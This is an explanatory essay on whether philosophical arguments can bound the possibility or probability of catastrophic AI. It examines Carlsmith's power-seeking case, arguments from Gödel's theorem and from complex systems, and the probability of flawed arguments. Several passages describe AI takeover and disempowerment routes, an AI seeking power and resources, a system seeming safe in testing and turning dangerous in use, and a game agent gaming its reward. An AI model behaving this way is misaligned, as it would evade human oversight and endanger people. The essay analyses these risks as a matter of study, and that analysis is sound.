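# Can philosophical argument limit how possible or how likely dangerous AI is?

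## What does it mean to bound the danger from AI by argument?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a text or planning a route. Some philosophers and computer scientists fear that a sufficiently advanced machine could cause catastrophic harm to humanity, and others think this fear is baseless. People on both sides have tried to settle the question by reasoning, before such machines exist. Some claim to prove that no machine will ever have general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Others argue that most goals a machine could have would give it a reason to seek power.

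Dangerous advanced AI is an AI system able to cause a catastrophe for humanity and, in some realistic circumstances, disposed or directed to do so. A bounding argument is one whose conclusion places the possibility or probability of dangerous advanced AI above or below some limit. The most ambitious are impossibility arguments, which are meant to show that something, such as machine general intelligence or provable safety, cannot exist. The type of limit matters because an author can easily defend a claim about what is possible and then draw a conclusion about what is likely.

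### Kinds of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten everyday claims that use "cannot" or a related word, each true for a different reason. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. The answer to "is that flight possible?" depends on what the person asking wants to know.

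Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A trip from London to New York in an hour is logically possible, and so is one in a hundredth of a second. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could build it. The trip in a hundredth of a second is physically impossible, because light needs nearly twice that long to cover the roughly 5,600 kilometres. The one-hour trip is physically possible, since a spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes. Whether people could build a craft that leaves London, lands in New York within the hour and delivers its passengers alive is an engineering question, and the answer depends on materials, money and the date. The probability that a paying passenger will make the trip by 2040 also depends on whether anyone chooses to build and operate such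 a craft. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, and its airlines retired it in 2003 with no successor, although engineers knew how to build one.

*The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner 2007) draws the kinds of possibility as nested circles, with the practically possible inside the physically possible and the physically possible inside the logically possible. (Most philosophers place a further kind, metaphysical possibility, between the logical and the physical, whose standing they dispute.) Some inferences between the circles need no further premise. Anything people can build is physically possible, so nobody will build what the laws of nature forbid. Reasoning in the opposite direction requires an added premise, which Mallozzi and colleagues call a "bridge principle". To move from the physics of the one-hour flight to its engineering, we must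 add that suitable materials exist at an affordable price. To move from the engineering to a probability, we must also add that somebody will want the flight enough to pay for it.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. In a footnote, he restricts the thesis to logical possibility and says it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a chosen goal to a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. If the thesis is true, we can't rely on intelligence alone to give an AI decent goals, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely engineers are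 to build the sand-counter.

Some sceptical arguments also leave out a premise they need. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects sceptical arguments in order to rebut them, so its versions may not be the best ones. One is that no clear path leads from current methods to general intelligence, so nobody needs to worry yet. But the lack of a clear path only shows what people don't know how to build now, and that can change quickly. In 1900 nobody knew how to build a powered aeroplane, and the first one flew three years later. The argument could still support a low probability for the near future, but only with a further premise about how fast methods change.

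"Possible" can also mean that the evidence does not rule something out. A detective who says that Fred cannot be the killer means that the known facts rule Fred out. Similarly, a person who says that AI might kill everyone may mean only that nothing known rules it out, which leaves open whether the laws of nature permit it. Evidence can also leave open something that is in fact impossible. Before chemists determined gold's atomic number, the evidence left open that it was 78, yet on the philosopher Saul Kripke's view nothing with that atomic number could have been gold. Being able to imagine a thing is therefore weak evidence that it could exist. Mallozzi and colleagues also report a warning from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who compares judgements of possibility to eyesight: people judge well about near objects and badly about distant ones, and should withhold judgement about the distant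 ones. A mind far beyond any human's is distant from everyday things like couches and cups, so people ought to be wary both of vivid stories in which such a mind wins and of confident claims that it never could.

### Upper and lower bounds

If an argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true, the probability of catastrophe cannot be above any upper bound the argument sets or below any lower bound it sets. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 are trivial. A non-trivial bound rules out some probability that a reasonable person might otherwise hold.

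Opinions about the danger from AI vary so widely that even a loose bound would be informative. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the philosophical arguments for catastrophe and found little consensus: a small group takes human extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and still others doubt that the risk deserves even that much concern. Establishing an upper bound of 50 percent on the probability of catastrophe would refute the first group, and establishing a lower bound of 1 percent would challenge the last.

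Carlsmith's (2021) estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* shows how bounds combine. He broke one route to catastrophe into six claims. The first is that powerful planning systems will be feasible by 2070, and the last is that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the probability of the whole route is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆. He arrived at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 percent. He presents these figures as unstable estimates and does not claim to rule out a true value of 1 percent or 40 percent.

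Such a product cannot exceed its smallest factor, because no factor is greater than 1. If a critic shows that one of the six claims has a probability of at most 10 percent, given the earlier ones, then the probability of catastrophe by Carlsmith's route is also at most 10 percent. This does not limit the total probability of catastrophe, because there are other routes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual, or the AI itself. An upper bound on the total requires a limit on all five, and a convincing proof that machines never form murderous intentions would address only the last.

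A lower bound, unlike an upper bound, can be set by considering only one route to catastrophe, because the probability of catastrophe by any route is at least the probability by that one. But the argument must set a minimum probability for every step along that route. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent for one route must also accept at least a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI of any kind by 2070, whatever they think about misuse or accidents.

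### The standard case for danger

The standard case, in brief, is that AI becomes very capable, its goals may conflict with ours, pursuing them gives it reason to gain power, and it succeeds. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the case into three steps: superhuman systems will pursue goals, the goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. Carlsmith divides it into six. Most bounding arguments concern the machines' capability, their motives, the means open to them, or the safeguards that people put in their way.

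The capability step of Carlsmith's argument requires systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power today, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that plan using a reasonably accurate picture of what power would get them. People who argue that machines can never be generally intelligent are attacking this step. The philosopher David Chalmers defends it by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so nothing in principle stops humans from producing it artificially. Bales and colleagues point out that the case requires less than either side often supposes. The machines need great skill at whatever is useful for gaining power, but they don't need consciousness or a single all-purpose intelligence.

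The argument that AI would have a motive for conflict with humans has two parts. Orthogonality is supposed to show that a very intelligent system could have goals at odds with human ones. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, serve a wide range of final goals. It is supposed to show why even a harmless-sounding goal might lead to conflict. For example, Bales and colleagues describe a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers. Some people hope to set an upper bound on the danger by arguing that intelligence brings good motives with it, or that machines have no motives of their own. Others hope to set a lower bound by arguing that most possible goals favour seeking power, but this doesn't settle how real systems get their goals.

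An AI that wants power may not be able to get it. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AIs could gain power: through superior ability, through numbers, since software is easy to copy, and by being given it, as when an army hands control of its drones to a computer. If the benefits of greater intelligence level off, so that a much smarter planner does only slightly better than a human one, superior ability matters less, but AIs could still gain power in the other two ways.

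Safeguards might also limit the danger, since people design these systems, can test them, and have a strong commercial reason not to harm their customers. But Bales and colleagues note that competition encourages haste and that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous once in use. Designers also fail to specify what they want. One system, trained to win a boat-racing video game by earning points, steered in circles to collect points and ignored the race. An upper bound at this step would need some assurance that people will catch such faults in time. Some authors argue that nobody can prove an advanced system safe, which would make that assurance harder to give.

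A few arguments skip all these steps and address the outcome directly, based on observations such as humanity's survival so far or the absence of visible alien civilisations.

### Philosophical arguments and their empirical premises

An argument is philosophical here if it relies mainly on concepts, logic, general principles or thought experiments. The sand-counting machine, for example, is a thought experiment. Bostrom's case for orthogonality depends heavily on his concept of intelligence. He means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and someone who included moral insight in the definition would reach a different thesis.

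Hardly any of the interesting cases are purely philosophical, though. According to one popular argument, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should hesitate to build anything more intelligent than themselves. This argument depends on how humans gained that control, which is a question for biologists and historians, even though it looks like an application of a general principle about intelligence and power. Carlsmith calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", and observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

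The same holds for claims about goals. Some theorists argue that a machine with inconsistent preferences will come under pressure to make them consistent, and so will pursue its goals more single-mindedly. Grace replies that any such pressure is finite, and that how fast it would change a given system and how much single-mindedness a disaster requires are both empirical questions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes a similarly empirical approach. It pairs Carlsmith's premises with related claims that researchers can look for evidence about, including the claims that some systems will know what they are and will be able to tell training from deployment. An argument with a premise of this kind can still yield a bound, but the bound depends on what researchers find.

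### Three tests

A bounding argument must first be valid, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. When one is invalid, it is usually because a premise is missing. For example, the argument may go from a goal that a machine could have to one that it probably will have, or from what engineers cannot build today to what they never will. The author can often supply the missing premise, but the argument is then no stronger than that premise.

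A valid argument about AI may reach a conclusion that doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. A proof that machines cannot be conscious, for example, would leave the standard case for AI risk intact. Arguments that AI is dangerous can fall short in the same way. Grace points out that it is not enough to show that nobody can align an AI perfectly, meaning give it exactly the goals people intend. The question is whether they can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is. An argument also needs to specify which outcome it concerns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilisation separately, and Carlsmith's disempowerment differs from both, since people could lose all control over their future and go on living. An argument could therefore limit how likely extinction is without limiting how likely disempowerment is.

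Finally, any limit that an argument places on the risk must account for doubt about its premises. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments for catastrophe as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof", and arguments for safety deserve the same treatment. Someone who is 90 percent confident in the premises of a valid proof that the risk is zero still sees a 10 percent chance that the premises are false, in which case the proof sets no limit on the risk.

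## How far can a fallible argument lower or raise a probability?

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that if a scientist reports a one in a billion probability of a catastrophe for humanity, a reader would be naive to adopt that figure. The scientist calculated it on the assumption that the report's argument is sound, and scientists make mistakes. Among a billion arguments that looked this good, many would be bad.

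Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the proposition that the argument is sound. The laws of probability give:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only one of these quantities, P(X|A), which is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw at only one in a thousand. The second product is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the scientist's estimate, so the estimate has almost no effect on the total. If the scientist claims to have proved the catastrophe impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but the second product is still one in a million.

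Allowing for error in an argument nearly always raises a risk estimate as low as one in a billion, because almost any other probability is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could just as well have made an estimate too high as too low. Allowing for error lowers an estimate of 99.9 percent, and it hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent if the chance of a flaw is small.

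### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used journal retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. They cite an analysis of a large biomedical database, which estimated that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The figure is rough, since some retractions are for misconduct and physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers. Nobody has a comparable figure for philosophy, where journals seldom retract a paper because its argument is wrong and informed people routinely reject each other's arguments. It would take unusual confidence to put the chance of a flaw in any philosophical argument about AI as low as one in a thousand.

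An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Astronomers predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, take a theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and calculate. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory but a poor model. They neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

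If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds, the probability that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and C means that the calculations are correct. Philosophical arguments about AI seldom involve much calculation, but their logic plays a similar role. Consider a proof that no machine of a certain kind can be generally intelligent. Other people can check the logic line by line, and after a few years they may be 99.9 percent sure of it. They may be only 95 percent sure of the theory of intelligence behind it, and only 95 percent sure that the machines engineers actually build are of the kind that the proof covers. Multiplying the three gives about 90 percent, and almost all the remaining doubt is about matters that no amount of checking the logic can settle.

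### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the dispute over whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, one influential analysis put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. The analysis involved about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

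The safety argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance that a safety argument is flawed is not the same as the chance of a disaster.

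People also feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in sequence. Physical theory implies that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admire this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

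They still didn't think the safety report was enough. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, so anyone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths could accept a probability of at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the report was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

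This is the weakest point in their case, because they had no good way to estimate the chance of disaster if the safety argument was flawed. A physicist who put that chance at one in a million would have found the collider acceptable, and they could only reply that this estimate needed its own argument. A critic might also object that by their method nobody could safely drop a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

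Ord and colleagues' main point survives these doubts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk at Oxford in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may imply a number like that, but no human is reliable enough for anyone to believe it without qualification. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the reader's estimate in the first example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the scientist's figure.

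### Arguments that AI is safe

The computer scientist Cal Newport states flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Suppose someone goes further and argues that nobody can ever build a machine with general intelligence, and a reader is 90 percent confident that the argument is sound. Considering only catastrophes that would require such a machine, the risk is zero if the argument is sound. If the reader puts the risk at 10 percent if the argument is unsound, the total risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. A reader who cannot estimate that second risk can still conclude that the total is at most 10 percent.

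That is a useful result, but it is far from showing that the danger is negligible. The reader would need to be 99.999 percent confident in the argument to bring the risk down to one in a million, assuming the same 10 percent risk if the argument fails. Even a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would leave a risk of one in 10,000.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calculates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. With the 10 percent figure above, meeting that ceiling would require 99.9999 percent confidence. The comparison is debatable, because it leaves out the benefits of AI, and people accept much larger risks for things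 they value. But Price's criticism of those who dismiss the danger doesn't depend on the exact ceiling. He asks whether they have estimated the chance that they are wrong and compared it with the certainty needed when the stakes are so high.

AI developers face the same problem when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use. The conclusion is usually a yes-or-no claim, for example that releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends expressing confidence in that claim as a probability, partly so developers can see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

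### Arguments that AI is dangerous

Suppose that an argument, if sound, shows that catastrophe has a probability of 50 percent, and that a reader gives it a 20 percent chance of being sound. This case contributes 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, to the reader's total probability of catastrophe. In the other 80 percent of cases the argument fails, and the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The total therefore lies between 10 and 90 percent.

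Someone who wants readers to expect catastrophe therefore has to persuade them that the argument is probably sound. But doubting the argument is not enough to justify treating the risk as negligible, because a reader who gives it only a 2 percent chance of being sound must still accept a risk of at least 1 percent.

Suppose the same reader gives the argument for danger a 20 percent chance of being sound, and gives an argument that catastrophe is impossible a 30 percent chance. They can't both be sound, so there is a 50 percent chance that neither is. Her risk is then at least 10 percent and at most 60 percent. To narrow that range, she has to estimate the risk if both arguments fail.

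### Many weak arguments for safety

Several arguments for safety might be convincing together even if none is convincing alone. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that people who expect AI to kill everyone are wrong if even one good reason for safety is correct. Suppose there are ten such reasons, independent of one another, and each has a 20 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are false is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one is true is about 89 percent.

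He then lists eight reasons of his own, with probabilities that he cheerfully admits he made up:

| Reason for safety | Hanania's probability |
|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Getting AI to do what people want is fairly easy | 30% |
| AI will seek power only if people program it to | 25% |
| AI will be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with humans | 10% |
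| Powerful AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
| Intelligence is not a single thing, only a set of separate abilities | 35% |

Multiplying the chances that each reason is false gives 12 percent. (This differs from multiplying the steps of one catastrophic scenario, which has its own problems.) Hanania then assumes a 40 percent chance that nobody could prevent the catastrophe even in theory, and a 40 percent chance that politics would stop them if they could. That leaves a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe that people can prevent, which he considers high enough that some people should work on it.

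Hanania is right that it is a mistake to judge a case by the average quality of its arguments. But he multiplies the probabilities as if the reasons were independent, so that finding one false would not change the probability of the others. Suppose instead that all ten reasons in his first example depend on the assumption that an AI system will behave after release as it did in testing. If that assumption has a 40 percent chance of being true, and each reason has an even chance of being true when it is, then each reason still has a 20 percent chance overall. But there is a 60 percent chance that the assumption is false, and then all ten reasons are false. The chance that at least one is true drops from 89 percent to about 40 percent, and a hundred more reasons of the same kind could not raise it above 40 percent.

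Hanania admits that the third of his eight reasons may be part of the second and that the first is close to the last. The overlap is wider than that, because four of the reasons would all be false if a single machine became far better than everyone else at nearly everything. Research would not have stagnated, the returns to intelligence would not have diminished enough to protect anyone, no rival AI could keep the machine in check, and it would make little difference whether its abilities were one thing or many. If this has a 60 percent chance of happening, Hanania's probability for each reason stays the same, and the reasons are otherwise independent, the chance that all eight are false rises from 12 percent to about 26 percent. Without any assumption about how the reasons are related, his numbers imply only that this chance is at most 65 percent, because all eight can't be false more often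 than the most likely reason is false.

Hanania also needs each reason to be enough by itself to prevent catastrophe, and some don't look strong enough. He says himself that powerful AIs keeping one another in check could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If each reason, when true, has only an even chance of preventing catastrophe, the risk is about 38 percent, even if the reasons are all independent.

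Hanania expects that the risk would look even smaller if he listed ways of getting AI to do what people want and gave each a probability. That would be double counting, because if he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the problem is easy, all the ways it could be easy have to share that 30 percent. The list should lower his estimate of the risk only if it includes possibilities he had overlooked.

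One reader of the essay objected that the same method could show we are doomed, since there are many ways AI could kill us and only one has to happen. Ten independent dangers with a 5 percent chance each would give a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Both calculations can be correct given their inputs, but there is only one probability of catastrophe, so someone who gets 12 percent from a list of reasons for safety and 40 percent from a list of dangers needs to find out which list is wrong.

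### When no argument succeeds

The economist Tyler Cowen recommends something close to being convinced by none of the arguments on either side in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring when it first appeared, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He calls for "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning about the future. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they reason from scratch, because destruction is easier to describe than the many things that hold a society together.

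Scott Alexander replied in a post on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, and that would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1 percent chance wouldn't help, because they need not be equally likely. Past cases don't settle the matter either. A hundred or so major inventions have failed to kill humanity, but Alexander counters that when earlier human species gave rise to more intelligent ones, the new species wiped out the old. Anyone who relies on one of these records has to explain why it is the right one.

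Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make catastrophe unlikely. Each catastrophic scenario may be improbable, but there are many of them, and their probabilities add up. If 30 of a hundred equally likely futures end in disaster, each future has a 1 percent chance, but the risk of disaster is 30 percent. Cowen's distrust of long arguments is a good reason to have less confidence in an argument for danger. That lowers the minimum risk the argument can establish, but it doesn't set a maximum.

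Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is also questionable. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. As with the list of things the aliens might do, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. But Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI. After a lot of thought, he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent, and he complains that Cowen offers no number.

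Cowen has reasons besides uncertainty for going ahead with AI, and Alexander's quotations leave out much of this reasoning. Cowen argues that the long period of stability most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so stopping AI would not preserve it. In his view, people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, but with AI they at least get large benefits, including help against other threats to humanity. He also thinks China might take the lead if America waited, and in 2023 he saw no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He supports research on making AI safer and has funded some of it. In a Bloomberg column later that year, Cowen (2023) again said such work deserves encouragement, but observed that pessimists about AI almost never adjust their investments to match their beliefs.

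This is an argument about what to do, and someone who puts the risk at 5 percent or even 20 percent could accept it. The argument depends on how the dangers of going ahead compare with those of holding back. Radical agnosticism makes that comparison harder, because if nobody can foresee the effects of building AI, nobody can foresee the effects of delaying it either.

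## Can it be proved that machines will never have general intelligence?

The reader in the earlier example was 90 percent confident that no machine can ever have general intelligence. Whether that much confidence is justified depends on the arguments. The three that come closest to a proof start from mathematical logic, the physics of complex systems, and the theory of how much computation problems require.

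### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994, used a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that human minds are not computers. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a machine could check every derivation. A formal system is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that means, in effect, "F cannot prove G".

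Suppose F could prove G. F is strong enough to check its own proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. That would be a contradiction. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

Lucas and Penrose build on this roughly as follows:

1. If a mathematician's reasoning is a computation, some formal system F captures everything she can prove.
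2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So F does not capture her reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

The argument's weak point is the claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if her reasoning is F, she can't prove F's consistency either.

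She might have good grounds, short of proof, for thinking a simple system consistent. But the F in this argument would have to generate everything she could ever prove, and nobody could examine all its axioms. Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. In 1902 the second volume of Gottlob Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already at the printer when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his axioms led to a contradiction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas had shown, at most, that if a mind is a machine, it cannot find out which machine it is.

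A machine also doesn't have to be consistent. Language models, which learn to predict text, often contradict themselves, as people do, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent reasoner can assert. Penrose holds that human mathematicians correct their mistakes and that what they would accept on reflection is reliable. But machines can correct mistakes too, and the dispute is over whether anyone can know that human judgement is consistent, even on reflection.

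Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that for each machine there is a mathematical truth that people can know and that machine cannot prove. Machines might still be able to do chemistry or run a company. Simon (2024) observes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that dealing with a complicated environment might need only computational abilities, even if Lucas and Penrose are right about mathematics. If the human advantage comes from physical processes in the brain that no computer can reproduce, as Penrose believes, someone might build a device that uses the same processes.

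### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In a review, Saba (2022) called the book's case perhaps the strongest anyone has made against human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is produced by a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Engineering such intelligence would require software that emulates this system, and writing the software would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. They claim that complex systems cannot be modeled this way, so the intelligence cannot be engineered.

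Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Simon (2023), in another review, lists seven features they attribute to complex systems. For example, the parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time, small differences at the start lead to large ones later, and outside energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. The weather and the stock market are complex in this sense. The opposite is a "logic system", such as a simple engineered device, whose behaviour people can predict from equations.

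Another of the seven features is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the typical player has about 50 pence after 100 rounds, while the expected wealth is about £13,000 because a few very lucky players win enormous sums.

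This matters for AI because of how machines learn. Training adjusts a program f to reduce its average error on n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far off the program's answer is. A low error in training is good evidence of a low error in use only if the examples met in use come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution in deployment always differs from the one in training. They conclude that no sample of past human behaviour can ever be adequate.

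The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code model it exactly, and a program can work out how to profit from it. If the program stakes only a quarter of its wealth each round, it multiplies that wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and it typically gains about 0.6 percent a round instead of losing about 5 percent. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, they need to show that some feature of those systems other than non-ergodicity alone prevents machines from modelling them.

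These arguments also assume that a program will fail if nothing guarantees its success. When training and deployment differ, a program may do much worse, slightly worse or no worse, depending on what has changed and what it has learned. A program trained to add three-digit numbers will fail on ten-digit ones if it has memorised answers, but succeed if it has learned to carry. A proof of impossibility would have to show that no program could learn anything that also works in the new cases people deal with.

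People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But they also hold that the mind is entirely physical, so they accept that at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world without first acquiring an accurate mathematical model of it. They therefore need to explain why a computer could cope only if it had such a model.

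Simon presents the difficulty as a dilemma about the word "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the surrounding complex systems, then humans don't cope. They can't tell whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella. If coping means getting by like this, with rules of thumb that usually work, then a computer might also cope without accurate models.

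### Copying the brain and matching its abilities

Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the system that produces it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulation, in which a machine goes through the same internal steps as a person, from simulation, in which it gives the same outputs for the same inputs by any method. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as a clerk multiplying on paper, and nobody had to model the clerk's brain to design it. Rapaport, an AI researcher, says that most of his colleagues aim for simulation.

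Calculation may be a special case because it has exact rules, unlike conversation. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count language models among them. But they think intelligence depends on the working of the whole system, and they point out that drugs or illness affecting only part of the brain can impair it. That is true of brains, but it doesn't show that a differently designed machine would need the same parts, just as a petrol engine's need for spark plugs doesn't show that an electric motor needs them.

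A model can also be good enough without predicting what any particular brain will do. Meteorologists can't say which houses a hurricane will hit a week from now, but they can build a simulated hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Simon argues that engineers might similarly fail to copy any individual person and still produce something with human-level intelligence. He also draws a comparison with the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but still made music. An inexact copy could be enough for AGI, but it might not be enough for uploading, the idea that people could survive as computer copies of their own brains, because the copy might not be the same person.

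None of this shows that general intelligence can be simulated. It does mean that Landgrebe and Smith can't infer that AGI is impossible from the difficulty of modelling the brain without a separate argument that AGI requires such a model.

### What kind of impossibility?

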